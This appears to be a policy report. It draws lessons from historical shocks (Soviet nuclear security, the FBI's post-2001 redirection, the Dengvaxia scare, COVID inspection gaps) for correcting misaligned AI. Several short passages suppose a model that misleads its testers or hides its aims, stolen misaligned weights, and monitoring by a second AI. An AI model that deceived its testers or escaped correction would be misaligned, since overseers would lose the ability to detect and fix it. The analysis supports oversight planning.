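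Securing the loose plutonium and uranium took longer. Washington and Moscow first discussed it in 1992, but negotiations held up joint projects until 1994. According to the National Academies committee, the United States had spent a total of $6.4 million by the end of the 1994 budget year and about $342 million four years later. American specialists who visited in 1994 had guessed that the full job would cost billions. By 1999, US teams were working at almost every site but had reached every building at very few of them. The Moscow Times' *Ministry Says Low-Grade Nuclear Thefts Up* reports an official's statement that Russia's Interior Ministry had sent 6,000 more servicemen to guard nuclear sites in 1994 and 1995.

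The most complete success was in Kazakhstan. In 1992 Kazakh officials taking inventory of what the Soviet Union had left behind found a cache of highly enriched uranium at a metals plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire*, even the local authorities had not been told about work at the plant. Kazakhstan asked the United States to take the uranium away. Janet Bogue, an American diplomat there, recalled in an oral history for ADST, a diplomatic history association, that Washington didn't believe the material was highly enriched until her team sent back samples.

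RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* describes how 31 Americans arrived secretly in Kazakhstan in October 1994 and spent nearly a month packing 581 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium into 448 barrels. In November they flew it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The uranium was enough for 20 to 25 bombs, depending on the estimate, and weighed more than ten times as much as the stolen material in the largest public tallies. The flight came two years after the uranium was discovered, partly because it was hard to persuade people in a capital the collapse had not damaged that the problem was real.

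Western governments set up science centres, chiefly the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid weapons researchers to do civilian work. In Ball and Gerber's survey, 61% agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged more non-military research. Critics replied that the money also kept weapons institutes alive, and one told the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that this had probably undone whatever good the grants did. That objection concerns Russia's own weapons, whereas the centres existed to keep the knowledge from spreading elsewhere. But an earlier National Academies review of the Moscow centre warned that no grant would stop a determined spy, and that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage.

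### Why no stolen weapon has been used

Nobody is known to have used a stolen Soviet nuclear weapon or built one from stolen Soviet material. Outside aid is the most popular explanation, and it is a strong one for the warheads and the Kazakh uranium, since aid helped remove these targets for theft. It explains much less about the thefts that did occur, because all the diversions that Potter and Sokova could date to those years had happened by May 1994, when the United States had spent almost nothing on securing materials. Aid may have helped produce the lull that followed, with no confirmed trafficking case between mid-1995 and 1998, but Potter and Sokova also took seriously the possibility that smugglers had become better at avoiding detection.

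Weak demand fits the early thefts better. The sellers looked for customers for months and mostly found undercover police. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Smuggling and International Terrorism* raised the possibility that terrorists and hostile governments preferred other weapons, or that governments preferred to make their own bomb material. It also raised the possibility that professionals ran a hidden market, which police stings would have missed. After 1998 the few known shipments seemed more likely to head towards the Middle East than towards Western Europe, which is some reason to doubt that demand stayed weak.

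Loyalty probably held back many scientists. Ball and Gerber found that most of their respondents felt a strong sense of moral responsibility and national duty. But *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, which uses the same survey data, showed that younger scientists held more individualistic views, so this protection may weaken with each generation. Loyalty also did not stop insiders at Podolsk or the naval bases from stealing nuclear material.

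Luck also mattered. Police caught Smirnov with his uranium at the railway station only because they were there on other business. German police found the six grams of plutonium at Tengen while searching a suspect's flat for something else.

A less noticed explanation is that the Russian state never failed completely. In 1994 the KGB's successor still ran security in the closed cities, and the known thefts came mainly from less protected fuel plants, research institutes and naval stores. *Structure amid change* (Budjeryn, 2026) attributes the outcome for the warheads to the stabilising influence of the global nuclear order, whose treaties and institutions already had a place for one nuclear-armed Soviet successor but not for four.

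These explanations cover different parts of the record. Weak demand and luck seem to explain most of the outcome in the first three years, when the damage was worst and help had barely arrived. This is worrying because nobody brought about either one, and they would not necessarily recur.

### A rescuer who was still standing

Restoring nuclear security depended on help from the United States, which the collapse had not hurt. It had money to spare and laboratories with many experts in guarding and measuring uranium. Russia let many of them in, though it never opened some of its warhead plants. When the Russian economy sank again in 1998, the Department of Energy dropped its plan to reduce spending from 1999 and committed to a longer programme. A worldwide financial crisis or a war among the great powers would strain the countries giving help as well as those needing it. AI is also vulnerable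 because so few people anywhere could investigate a failing model that a single shock might occupy most of them.

Theft of nuclear material also seems easier to detect and reverse than theft of a model's weights. A good inventory will reveal a missing fuel rod, but copying weights leaves the originals in place, so even the most careful inventory would show nothing missing. A company would need staff to catch the copying in progress by checking records of who had access and how much data left the building. Project Sapphire removed the uranium from Kazakhstan by moving it to Tennessee, whereas seizing one copy of a set of weights leaves every other copy in use. Running a large model takes a lot of computing power, which limits the number of thieves who pose a serious threat, but far more organisations can rent computers than can build a bomb.

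A developer can repair only the copies of a model it controls. If a misaligned model were stolen during a shock, an alignment failure that one company could have fixed could become one that nobody can fix everywhere. This part of the argument is inference, because there has been no comparable theft of a misaligned model to test it against.

The scientists are a closer parallel to AI than the uranium, because knowledge, like model weights, can spread without leaving its owner. Western governments could not take back what a weapons designer had already told a foreign buyer, so they paid designers before any were tempted to sell. Similarly, when an AI company is running out of money, its weights are safest if somebody has arranged in advance to keep paying the people who guard them, even while creditors argue over who owns the rest of the company. Keeping hungry guards at their posts in the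 winter of 1998 cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but a foreign government still had to provide the money.

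## After 11 September 2001: how the response to one threat weakened the guard against others

The Soviet collapse left nuclear guards unpaid. In the United States, by contrast, spending on security rose steeply after al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Yet the government got worse at some of its existing work, because it moved people and attention from jobs that still needed doing to counterterrorism. This *redirection* of effort can happen even in a rich state with growing budgets.

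Investigating fraud and preparing for natural disasters were among the jobs that suffered. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005, and a financial crisis in which mortgage fraud played some part peaked in 2008. People have argued ever since about how much the response to the attacks was to blame.

### Fewer agents on fraud

In May 2002 the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) made counterterrorism and counterintelligence its top two priorities and moved more than 500 agents to counterterrorism. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization*, 400 of them came from drug investigations. White-collar crime, such as fraud and similar financial offences, ranked seventh on the new list.

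The same office's follow-up audit, *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), compared the budget years 2000 and 2004:

| | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working on traditional crime | 6,664 | 4,474 | −33% |
| Criminal cases opened | 62,782 | 34,451 | −45% |
| Agents working on financial crime | 1,641 | 1,335 | −19% |
| Financial crime cases opened | 17,402 | 10,463 | −40% |
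| Agents working on bank fraud under $100,000 | 111 | 20 | −82% |

"Traditional crime" here means drugs, violent crime, white-collar crime, organised crime and civil rights offences. The FBI had formally moved 1,143 positions away from this work, but the work actually lost 2,190 agents, nearly twice as many. FBI officials explained that headquarters had told field offices to make sure no terrorism matter went unaddressed. The order set no limit on how many agents could be moved to terrorism, so criminal work got whoever was left. Nobody had decided the minimum number of agents it needed to be safe.

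Even public corruption, the FBI's top criminal priority, lost agents and cases, although the FBI showed the auditors that it had increased its effort again in 2005. Corporate fraud, the top priority within financial crime after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, gained agents, so the cuts fell mostly on smaller frauds. Field offices set minimum dollar amounts for opening a case, which helps to explain why the number of cases fell twice as fast as the number of agents.

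Other agencies could in principle have taken over the FBI's white-collar cases, but the auditors concluded that none had substantially filled the gap. They surveyed about 3,500 state and local police agencies and received 1,265 replies. Only 9% said that the FBI's shift had harmed their own white-collar investigations, and 61% reported no effect. In interviews, however, local officials said that bank fraud was the main thing they could not handle alone, because they lacked the staff, the expertise and often the legal authority. A police department that had never investigated bank fraud could truthfully report no effect on its own work even if nobody took on the cases the FBI had dropped.

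Drug enforcement held up better because the Drug Enforcement Administration already did the same work as the FBI. Congress's auditors found no conclusive effect on drug enforcement from the FBI's shift to terrorism, according to ScienceBlog's *Data mixed on FBI's post 9/11 shift to terrorism from drugs*. The two agencies together opened about 10% fewer new drug cases, probably in part because of a decision to pursue larger drug organisations.

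Expertise was harder to replace than agents. A retired official of the FBI's Los Angeles office told the Los Angeles Times (*FBI Shift Crimps White-Collar Crime Probes*) that about 185 agents there worked on white-collar crime, civil rights and corruption when he left, and that he had heard the number had since fallen to about 75. He expected the FBI to lose its contacts and its knowledge of the field too, and said that once lost, they could never be regained.

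### Whether fraud increased

The fall in cases shows that the FBI was looking less, but it doesn't show that fraud increased. The terrorism work may not have caused the whole fall, either. *Federal Agencies Blame Terrorism For Investigation Decline*, by the campaign group Judicial Watch, cites a study which found that the FBI sent prosecutors 51% fewer criminal cases over two decades, while referrals fell by 67% at the Secret Service and 36% at the tax authorities. Judicial Watch pointed out that the last two agencies do not focus on terrorism. Something broader than the attacks was perhaps reducing enforcement across agencies.

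The economist Trung Nguyen got round this problem in *The Effectiveness of White-Collar Crime Enforcement* (2021) by comparing areas served by different FBI field offices, since the attacks changed the work of some offices much more than others. Miami, for example, kept about the same number of financial crime squads between 2000 and 2004, while Phoenix lost some of its five. A nationwide trend should reduce enforcement around both kinds of office. If the terrorism work was responsible, enforcement should fall more, and fraud rise more, around the offices that changed most.

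Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraud rose by 10% in areas where the local office barely changed its work and by 25% where the office moved heavily into counterterrorism. Economists would treat the 10% rise as what would have happened anyway and attribute the other 15 percentage points to the shift.

However, the offices that cut fraud work the most might have been the ones that expected the least fraud. Nguyen therefore needed a measure of the pressure on each office to shift to counterterrorism that did not depend on the office's own choices. She used the size of the local Muslim population, reasoning that the FBI pushed counterterrorism harder where more Muslims lived and that the population's size was unrelated to the amount of fraud.

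She found that offices that shifted more of their effort to counterterrorism had a significantly larger fall in the white-collar cases they referred for prosecution. Wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions then rose more in the areas those offices covered.

The result depends on the assumption that fraud would otherwise have followed the same trend in both kinds of area. American Muslims live mostly in and around large cities, which also have more banks and traders, and a recession and a falling stock market hit the country at about the same time as the attacks. If those conditions encouraged fraud more in big cities, some of the fraud attributed to the FBI would have had other causes. Investigators who look less usually find less, however, so a measure that relied on their findings would have erred in the opposite direction and made fraud appear to fall.

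Nguyen also found that when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, closed some of its regional offices, insider trading increased at nearby companies compared with similar companies elsewhere. No terrorist attack was involved, which makes it easier to believe that less oversight was the cause in the FBI study too.

Unlike the aircraft at Überlingen, people tempted to commit fraud react to the chance of getting caught, and fraud grew when investigators turned their attention elsewhere.

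### Mortgage fraud and the crisis of 2008

Critics of the FBI's shift have also linked it to the financial crisis. The Center for Public Integrity's *FBI Struggles to Confront Multiple Threats* lists mortgage fraud among the crimes whose prosecution fell as agents moved to terrorism. The link is plausible because the FBI stopped pursuing small bank frauds, and lying on a loan application is a small crime that does serious damage when thousands of people commit it. A senior FBI official had warned publicly in 2004 that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic. In the terms used for AI, people had noticed the failure, but the decision to act and the agents to do it were missing.

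Moving the agents probably let more mortgage fraud through and delayed its punishment, which would make the move a minor cause of the crisis's losses and no cause of the fragile banking system that spread them. Nguyen's study compares areas, so it can show that fraud grew more in some places than in others, but not how much lower fraud would have been nationally if the FBI had never moved anyone. The agents did not regulate banks, and much of the lending that went bad was legal, because lenders had lowered their standards openly and sold the loans on to investors. Banks had also borrowed heavily to hold mortgage investments, so a fall in house prices would have hurt them even if every application had been honest. Spain and Ireland also had housing booms and busts, which the FBI's move can't explain.

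Even a crisis of that size sent only some of the agents, if any, back to financial crime. By 2007 the Justice Department had still not replaced at least 2,400 agents who had moved to counterterrorism, according to a Seattle Post-Intelligencer investigation summarised in AviationPros' *FBI's Focus on Fighting Terrorism* (2007). The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research group that collects federal enforcement data, estimated in *Slump in FBI White Collar Crime Prosecutions* (2013) that white-collar prosecutions recommended by the FBI would be 45% lower that year than ten years earlier. A shortage of people was not the reason, because the FBI had about 2,700 more agents in 2012 than in 2001.

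Governments also redirect investigators when there has been no attack. Bantz (2026), in *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms*, reported that federal investigations of tax schemes fell by 63% in 2025 as the Trump administration moved agents from financial crime to immigration enforcement. The consultancy Brattle counted 51 federal financial fraud cases that year, the fewest in a decade. The count had also fallen in each of the two previous years, so the decline began before the administration moved the agents.

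### Emergency planning before Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was independent until 2003, when it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. It had long planned for terrorism alongside floods and earthquakes, an approach that emergency managers call *all-hazards*. Two presidential directives required the new department to keep that approach, but one of the directives and Congress also required it to put special emphasis on terrorism.

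The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, released *Homeland Security* (2005) 18 days before Katrina struck. It found that almost three of every four dollars Congress gave the department for police, fire and other emergency services in 2005 went to programmes aimed explicitly at terrorism. The two largest had grown from about $130 million in 2001 to almost $2 billion. All-hazards grants had grown more slowly. The administration wanted to cut the main grant for fire departments from $715 million to $500 million the following year. Federal planners used 15 emergency scenarios to decide which skills the country needed, and 12 of them were terrorist attacks.

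Local emergency services objected at the time. When GAO asked whether the Department of Homeland Security's training, exercises and grants covered all hazards, 31 of the 39 local departments that answered said no. Officials in ten departments said a hurricane, flood or wildfire was much more likely in their area than an attack with weapons of mass destruction. GAO had not chosen the departments at random, so the numbers may not hold for the whole country.

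Hurricane Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands on the Gulf Coast went without basic essentials for almost a week, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). The storm arrived when and where forecasters had predicted, and officials had rehearsed for a similar hurricane the year before. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, Richard Skinner, concluded that the department's focus on terrorism had left it unable to deal with the aftermath, according to WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006).

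FEMA's director, Michael Brown, claimed that before the storm he had repeatedly told senior White House officials that FEMA lacked the money and staff for a catastrophe and that its parent department was depriving it of both, according to additional views printed with the Senate committee's *Hurricane Katrina*. Brown resigned two weeks after the storm with much of the blame on him, so he had good reason to shift some of it to others. But his account fits the direction of the spending that GAO had documented before Katrina.

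The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studies how disasters change policy, argues that the attacks gave no good reason to restructure emergency management. In his view, the government restructured it anyway around a top-down model of command that ignored how local emergency services work, and this seriously weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters.

### Older and more local causes

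New Orleans flooded because its floodwalls and levees failed. FEMA did not build them, and the errors in their design dated from well before 2001. The Senate committee blamed officials at every level of government and, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Katrina report blasts Bush, White House*, also found that the city had neglected for years to prepare for large emergencies.

FEMA's history also makes the merger look less decisive. As an independent agency, it responded so slowly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 that Congress considered abolishing it. As part of the new department, it got through four hurricanes in Florida in 2004 without a comparable breakdown. After Katrina, the senators wanted to abolish FEMA, but they proposed keeping its replacement inside the Department of Homeland Security, with a director who could go straight to the president during a disaster. They evidently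 did not think the merger alone had caused the failure.

So redirection can't explain the flood, but it could explain part of the slow and confused response, because responding to disasters is FEMA's job. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on fraud, because nobody can compare FEMA with a similar agency that kept its old priorities, and Katrina would have overwhelmed many well-prepared agencies.

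### What the attacks built

The government also gained much new capacity after 2001. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, a single director to oversee the intelligence agencies, and a federal workforce to screen airline passengers. The FBI set up a National Security Branch, and the number of its intelligence analysts grew from about 1,100 to more than 3,000 in ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation and Terrorism Investigations*. The FBI also tripled the number of its Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which federal agents work alongside local police. Most of the officials whom the Justice Department's auditors interviewed in 2005 said that relations between law enforcement agencies had improved. Local police reported getting more information about terrorism, though they also wanted more about gangs.

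Whether these gains made up for the losses depends partly on how far the two kinds of work overlap. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities the Department of Homeland Security wanted emergency services to have were useful for both terrorist attacks and natural or accidental disasters. Search and rescue, for example, is the same job after a bomb as after an earthquake. Money for these shared skills also helped prepare for hurricanes, and many local officials used terrorism grants to buy equipment that they could also use in ordinary emergencies. Spending on prevention did not carry over in this way, because intelligence work that can stop a bomber does nothing about a hurricane.

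AI testing probably has much of this overlap. Someone who can test a frontier model for dangerous hacking skills has much of the training needed to test it for misalignment. If a serious AI-assisted cyberattack led a government to hire more testers, it would have more people able to investigate a misaligned model. But the overlap also makes misalignment testers the obvious people to move to cyber work. A testing body with a few dozen specialists, told to address every cyber threat, could easily end up like the FBI's bank fraud teams, with nobody left working on misalignment even though nobody had decided to stop that work. It would also report fewer signs of misalignment, and busy ministers might take that as evidence that the risk had fallen.

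The Justice Department's auditors recommended that the FBI work out realistically how many agents each of its programmes needed. For an AI testing body, this would mean deciding before an emergency how many staff, at minimum, will keep working on misalignment during it, since few people will argue for that work in the week after an attack. The FBI's experience also suggests identifying in advance which other organisation could take over work that the body has to drop. A second agency with the same powers and skills already handled drug enforcement, but there was no equivalent for small bank frauds.

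A shock does not always narrow people's attention. Nguyen, Grace Fan and Xi Wu found that after a major hurricane, the affected regional offices of the Environmental Protection Agency inspected factories outside the disaster zone more often and for longer, and those factories released fewer toxic chemicals. The hurricane seems to have made inspectors more worried about the hazards they were already responsible for, whereas the FBI's agents got a new job. An AI disaster could have either effect on the people who test models, depending on whether those in charge treat it as a warning about AI systems in general or as a problem with one kind of attack.

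## The Dengvaxia scare in the Philippines: lost trust and the next warning

A government can keep its staff and budget through a shock and still lose the public's trust. In the Philippines, a scare over a dengue vaccine in late 2017 left many parents doubting vaccines in general, and large measles outbreaks followed. The case is relevant to the third step of correction, convincing others that a danger is real, because an alarm about one AI danger could change how people respond to a later alarm about another.

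### A narrow warning and a broad panic

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. Dengvaxia, from the French company Sanofi Pasteur, was the first licensed vaccine against it. In April 2016 the Philippine Department of Health began offering it in schools to children aged nine and over in the worst-affected regions. According to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose by November 2017, including about 370,000 who had received all three.

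That month Sanofi announced that the vaccine could make later dengue more severe in people who had never had the disease before vaccination. A second dengue infection is often worse than the first, and the vaccine seems to act as a first infection in someone who has not had one. Nobody knew which of the vaccinated children had never had dengue. Trial data suggested that 80 to 85% of them had already had it, which would leave roughly 125,000 to 166,000 at extra risk. The rest still got partial protection.

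Most countries responded by changing labels and guidelines, VOA reported. The Philippine government suspended the vaccine in December and threatened to sue Sanofi, and Congress held hearings. In January 2018 the Public Attorney's Office, which gives free legal help to the poor, began its own autopsies. In February a panel of experts from the University of the Philippines and its hospital found no direct link between the vaccine and deaths (Ong Lim, 2021). By March 2019 the Public Attorney's Office had linked at least 105 deaths to the vaccine without solid evidence, according to *Beyond the Dengvaxia scare* (philstar.com, 2019). The office also sued the former health secretary, Janette Garin, and other officials for rushing the programme, and in 2019 state prosecutors recommended criminal charges.

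It was hard to tell whether the vaccine had contributed to a particular child's death, because it protects only partially and some vaccinated children would have caught severe dengue anyway. A panel of doctors could estimate how many extra severe cases to expect among all the vaccinated children, but grieving parents wanted to know whether the vaccine had harmed their own child.

Heidi Larson, who led the main study of the scare's effect on public opinion, blamed politics for much of the panic. She told VOA that the announcement gave the new government a chance to attack its predecessor, which had bought the vaccine. In the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine press release *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, she called it "a spark that fuelled the flames of underlying political ferment".

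### What the survey measured

The Vaccine Confidence Project, which Larson directs at the London school, surveyed Filipinos in 2015, before the programme began. *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compares those answers with answers from a new survey in 2018. Both surveys used the same method to draw a nationally representative sample, with 1,000 respondents in 2015 and 1,500 in 2018. The table shows their results alongside later figures from the Vaccine Confidence Project's *The Philippines*, which count everyone who agreed, even mildly.

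| Statement | Strongly agree, 2015 | Strongly agree, 2018 | Agree at all, 2015 | Agree at all, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are important | 93% | 32% | 99% | 71% |
| Vaccines are safe | 82% | 21% | 98% | 83% |
| Vaccines are effective | 82% | 22% | 98% | 87% |

Samples of this size have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance can't explain a fall of 60 points. But the headline numbers include only people who strongly agreed. A mother who moved from "strongly agree" to a milder answer adds as much to the fall as one who came to believe vaccines are dangerous, though only the second is likely to refuse a measles injection.

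The survey also can't separate the effect of Sanofi's announcement from that of the prosecutions, the headlines or anything else that happened in those three years. Co-author Kenneth Hartigan-Go is a former health undersecretary and was among the officials sued. That is a reason to be cautious about the paper's account of who was to blame, but much less so about the percentages.

Confidence then partly recovered. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020) combined 290 surveys from 149 countries in a statistical model. It estimated that strong agreement in the Philippines was about 23 points lower in December 2019 than in November 2015 on each of the three questions (uncertainty range roughly 6 to 40 points). The country fell from the top ten in the world to 70th or lower. The estimated drop is smaller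 than the 2018 fall partly because opinion had improved by late 2019, and perhaps partly because such a model smooths out sudden swings. In 2022, over a quarter of respondents still did not agree that vaccines are important for children, but the dengue scare may not be the main reason, because the COVID-19 pandemic had come in between.

### Whether the scare caused the measles outbreaks

Philippine officials immediately linked the scare to lower vaccination. *Dengue vaccine panic in Philippines* (Santos, 2018) quoted a health undersecretary as saying that only 60% of children were getting their scheduled vaccines, against a target of about 85%. A few weeks later, *Dengvaxia scare partly to blame for deadly measles outbreak* (2018) reported four measles outbreaks since December. The country had 20,827 measles cases in 2018 and 48,525 in 2019. When the government declared a wider outbreak in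 February 2019, the president's spokesman said that the scare had undermined confidence in vaccination, according to a news digest from the health-policy organisation KFF.

However, the Philippines had an even larger measles outbreak in 2014, with 58,848 cases, before anyone there could get Dengvaxia. *Progress Toward Measles Elimination*, a review of 1998 to 2014, attributed that resurgence to persistently low vaccination coverage. Unprotected children had accumulated over the years, and many were by then teenagers or young adults. The outbreaks of early 2018 began within weeks of Sanofi's announcement, so most of the people infected must have missed their vaccinations before it, for other reasons.

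Ulep and Uy (2022), in *An Assessment of the Expanded Program on Immunization (EPI) in the Philippines*, mainly blamed the government's supply system for low vaccination coverage. The share of children with all their basic vaccines fell to 65% in 2014, and poor planning and purchasing led to repeated shortages. They counted weak confidence in vaccines as a contributing factor. Their household data end with children born in 2016, so the study can explain why coverage was already poor before the scare, but not how much the scare worsened it.

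Yearly coverage figures conflict, so they don't settle whether the scare reduced vaccination. The government reported that the share of infants getting a first dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell from 81% in 2016 to 69% in 2017 and 66% in 2018. Most of that drop came in 2017, when the scare could have affected only the last month, and a change in how officials counted the target population may explain part of it. *Philippines* (2026), WHO and UNICEF's yearly review of the country's figures, rejects the reported drop and estimates 87% in every year from 2016 to 2019, based on household surveys.

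Those surveys can't rule out a dip, though. They covered children from 2016 and 2019, and WHO and UNICEF interpolated the two years between, so a fall in 2018 that had reversed by 2019 would not appear. The two agencies note that doubt after the dengue vaccine scare and trouble reaching remote areas may have contributed to the decline in reported coverage.

There is more direct evidence that the doubt spread beyond dengue. In January 2018, some parents in Zamboanga City refused to let schools give their children deworming tablets, which are not vaccines. The vaccine researcher Lulu Bravo told Asian Scientist that the scare had made it hard to recruit for trials of influenza and polio vaccines, and that she had lost one of her own trials because of it.

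So the scare probably worsened an outbreak that was coming anyway, though nobody can calculate by how much. Belief in vaccines also only loosely predicts what parents do. Migriño, Gayados and colleagues (2020) surveyed 110 parents and carers in Manila for *Factors affecting vaccine hesitancy among families with children 2 years old*, and found that 95.5% thought vaccines protect children, yet 36.4% were hesitant about them. Across countries, de Figueiredo and colleagues found that parents' reports of vaccinating at least one child had a correlation of 0.45 with strong belief that vaccines are important, and only 0.28 with belief that they are safe.

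### Crying wolf

Sanofi's warning was true, although others exaggerated it far beyond the evidence. The "cry wolf" effect instead concerns warnings after which nothing happens. Tornado warnings are good for studying it because one agency issues them all and anyone can check whether a tornado came. Barnes notes that 75% of tornado warnings in the United States in 2008 were false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After adjusting for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

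The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer notice. The weather service therefore could not save lives by issuing more warnings or fewer, since more warnings would catch more tornadoes but also produce more false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, not whether people ignored sirens. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways their adjustments missed, such as radar coverage. Research on how residents respond has given mixed results. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. A family that sees a funnel cloud five miles away may think the warning was right, while the official statistics count it as wrong because no tornado touched down inside the warned area. If residents don't know their local false-alarm rate, it is less clear how it could change their behaviour, though they may still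 get a general sense that warnings come to nothing.

A warning about AI would be much harder to check than one about a tornado or a vaccine. If a developer withdraws a model because testers think it is hiding its aims, and nothing bad happens, the public can't tell whether the withdrawal prevented harm or the testers were wrong. Stix and colleagues worry that vague use of the term "loss of control" will lead to false alarms and make the danger seem speculative. They propose three grades. *Deviation* covers events that are fairly easy to contain, *bounded* loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and *strict* loss of control covers permanent catastrophes such as human extinction. If a warning specified the grade, people could at least judge it against what followed. Without grades, people who had heard many minor incidents announced in the same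 alarming words would be less likely to believe a warning about a serious one.

### After an AI misuse event

Suppose criminals use a company's AI system to shut down hospitals in several cities, after the company said its safeguards would prevent this. A year later, a government testing body warns that a newer model is misleading its testers and should come off the market.

Distrust might make people more willing to believe the warning. After seeing AI do serious harm and a developer's assurances fail, they would find it plausible that another product is unsafe. The Dengvaxia case offers some support for this. Filipino parents readily believed the news that a vaccine was dangerous, and many believed something much worse than Sanofi had said, but they resisted advice to accept other vaccines. The loss of trust made warnings against vaccines more persuasive and warnings that vaccines were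 needed less so.

A misalignment warning mostly resembles the first kind, because it asks people to stop using something. It would resemble the measles campaign if people had to accept help from those they distrusted, such as an emergency update from the developer or a second AI system installed to monitor the first. Many plans for controlling advanced AI rely on such monitoring.

Distrust of experts has the opposite effect. If the testing body had approved the system that the criminals used, people would give less weight to whatever it said next. They might also assume from the earlier attack that criminals were behind the new model's behaviour too, and investigators would then look for the wrong cause. If politicians had spent the year blaming each other for what happened to the hospitals, people's belief in the second warning might depend on their party, as blame for the vaccine did in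 Manila.

The Philippine prosecutions could matter as much as public opinion. Bravo said that local health officials afraid of repercussions might become reluctant to approve research. An AI tester who has seen colleagues charged over an approval may refuse to approve anything, which is safe enough, but may also hesitate to put an uncertain warning in writing. Sanofi disclosed a real risk in its own product and faced lawsuits, while a company that kept quiet might have kept selling for several more years. Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, so a law that punishes disclosure more heavily than concealment would damage the first step of correction along with the third.

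Vaccination fails if enough parents refuse, whereas a few executives or ministers can restrict an AI model without asking the public. Lost public trust is therefore less dangerous for AI than it was for measles, although ministers rarely take costly measures that their voters think unnecessary. For a warning to work, those few people would also have to act on it, with some preparation already in place, as seems to have been the case for most successful warning shots.

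Opinion polls could help to show which way trust moves after an AI incident, but asking only whether people trust AI companies would not be enough. People who distrust these companies may be eager to believe an outside scientist's warning, or may have stopped listening to anyone who talks about AI. Pollsters could learn more by asking separately about developers, regulators and independent scientists, then describing a specific warning, varying at random who issues it, and asking whether the government should act. They would need to do this before an incident as well as after. Larson and colleagues could measure the damage in the Philippines only because the project had asked the same questions in 2015, when hardly anyone there doubted vaccines.

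## COVID-19: what happened to inspections and legislation on everything else

The US government reassigned investigators after the attacks of 11 September, but when COVID-19 spread in early 2020, many inspectors had to stop work because they couldn't safely travel or enter factories. Agencies count their inspections, so auditors could later measure how far oversight of other dangers fell and how long it took to recover. The pandemic also shows how much one problem can take attention or resources from another (*crowding out*) in legislation and public opinion.

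### Drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the factories that make medicines for the American market, 58% of which were abroad in 2023. In March 2020 it postponed all inspections except those it considered critical. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) gives the totals for each budget year, which runs from October to September:

| Budget year | Foreign inspections | Domestic inspections | Total |
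|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

The 2020 figures understate the halt in foreign inspections because they include more than five normal months. From March to the start of October 2020, the FDA made three foreign inspections, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years, according to Packaging World's *GAO Makes Recommendations to Improve FDA Foreign Inspection Program*. Domestic inspections returned to normal after 16 months, and foreign ones began to do so only after two years.

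The FDA mostly kept inspecting sites where it already suspected a problem, for example after a complaint, and postponed routine inspections. In 2021, 30% of its inspections found problems serious enough for regulatory action, up from 13% in 2019, probably because investigators who follow up a complaint are more likely to find something wrong. But the FDA did only 365 inspections in 2021, down from 1,671 in 2019, so the number that found serious problems fell by about half, from about 217 to about 110. Factories are unlikely to have improved that much. An agency that inspects only sites it already suspects misses the problems nobody has complained about, which routine inspections are meant to find.

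Missed visits also made later ones harder to plan. The FDA skipped more than 1,000 planned routine inspections in 2020, according to FDAnews. Its policy was to visit every factory at least once every five years, so overdue factories competed for inspectors with those its risk model rated most dangerous. The backlog was still affecting its choices in 2024, when it planned shorter visits to some low-risk factories to free up time. That year, the share of routine visits planned for higher-risk factories rose for the first time since the pandemic began.

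By 2023 the virus was no longer keeping inspectors at home, but inspections were still 36% below their 2019 level, which the FDA attributed to a shortage of experienced investigators. Its main pool has about 230 positions, and between October 2021 and June 2024 it hired 105 people and lost 105. New investigators can't inspect foreign factories until they have gained experience at home, so replacing an experienced investigator takes much longer than hiring a new one. The FDA attributed the departures to frequent travel, pay, workload, poor training and strain on family life. In 2019 GAO had already linked vacancies to falling inspections, so the pandemic did not create this problem, though a backlog would add to the workload.

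While its investigators were at home, the FDA relied more on reports from foreign regulators, reviewed factories' records remotely and sometimes watched production by live video. Some of the record reviews led it to block imports and send investigators later. But GAO told Congress that these tools were not a long-term substitute for inspections, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

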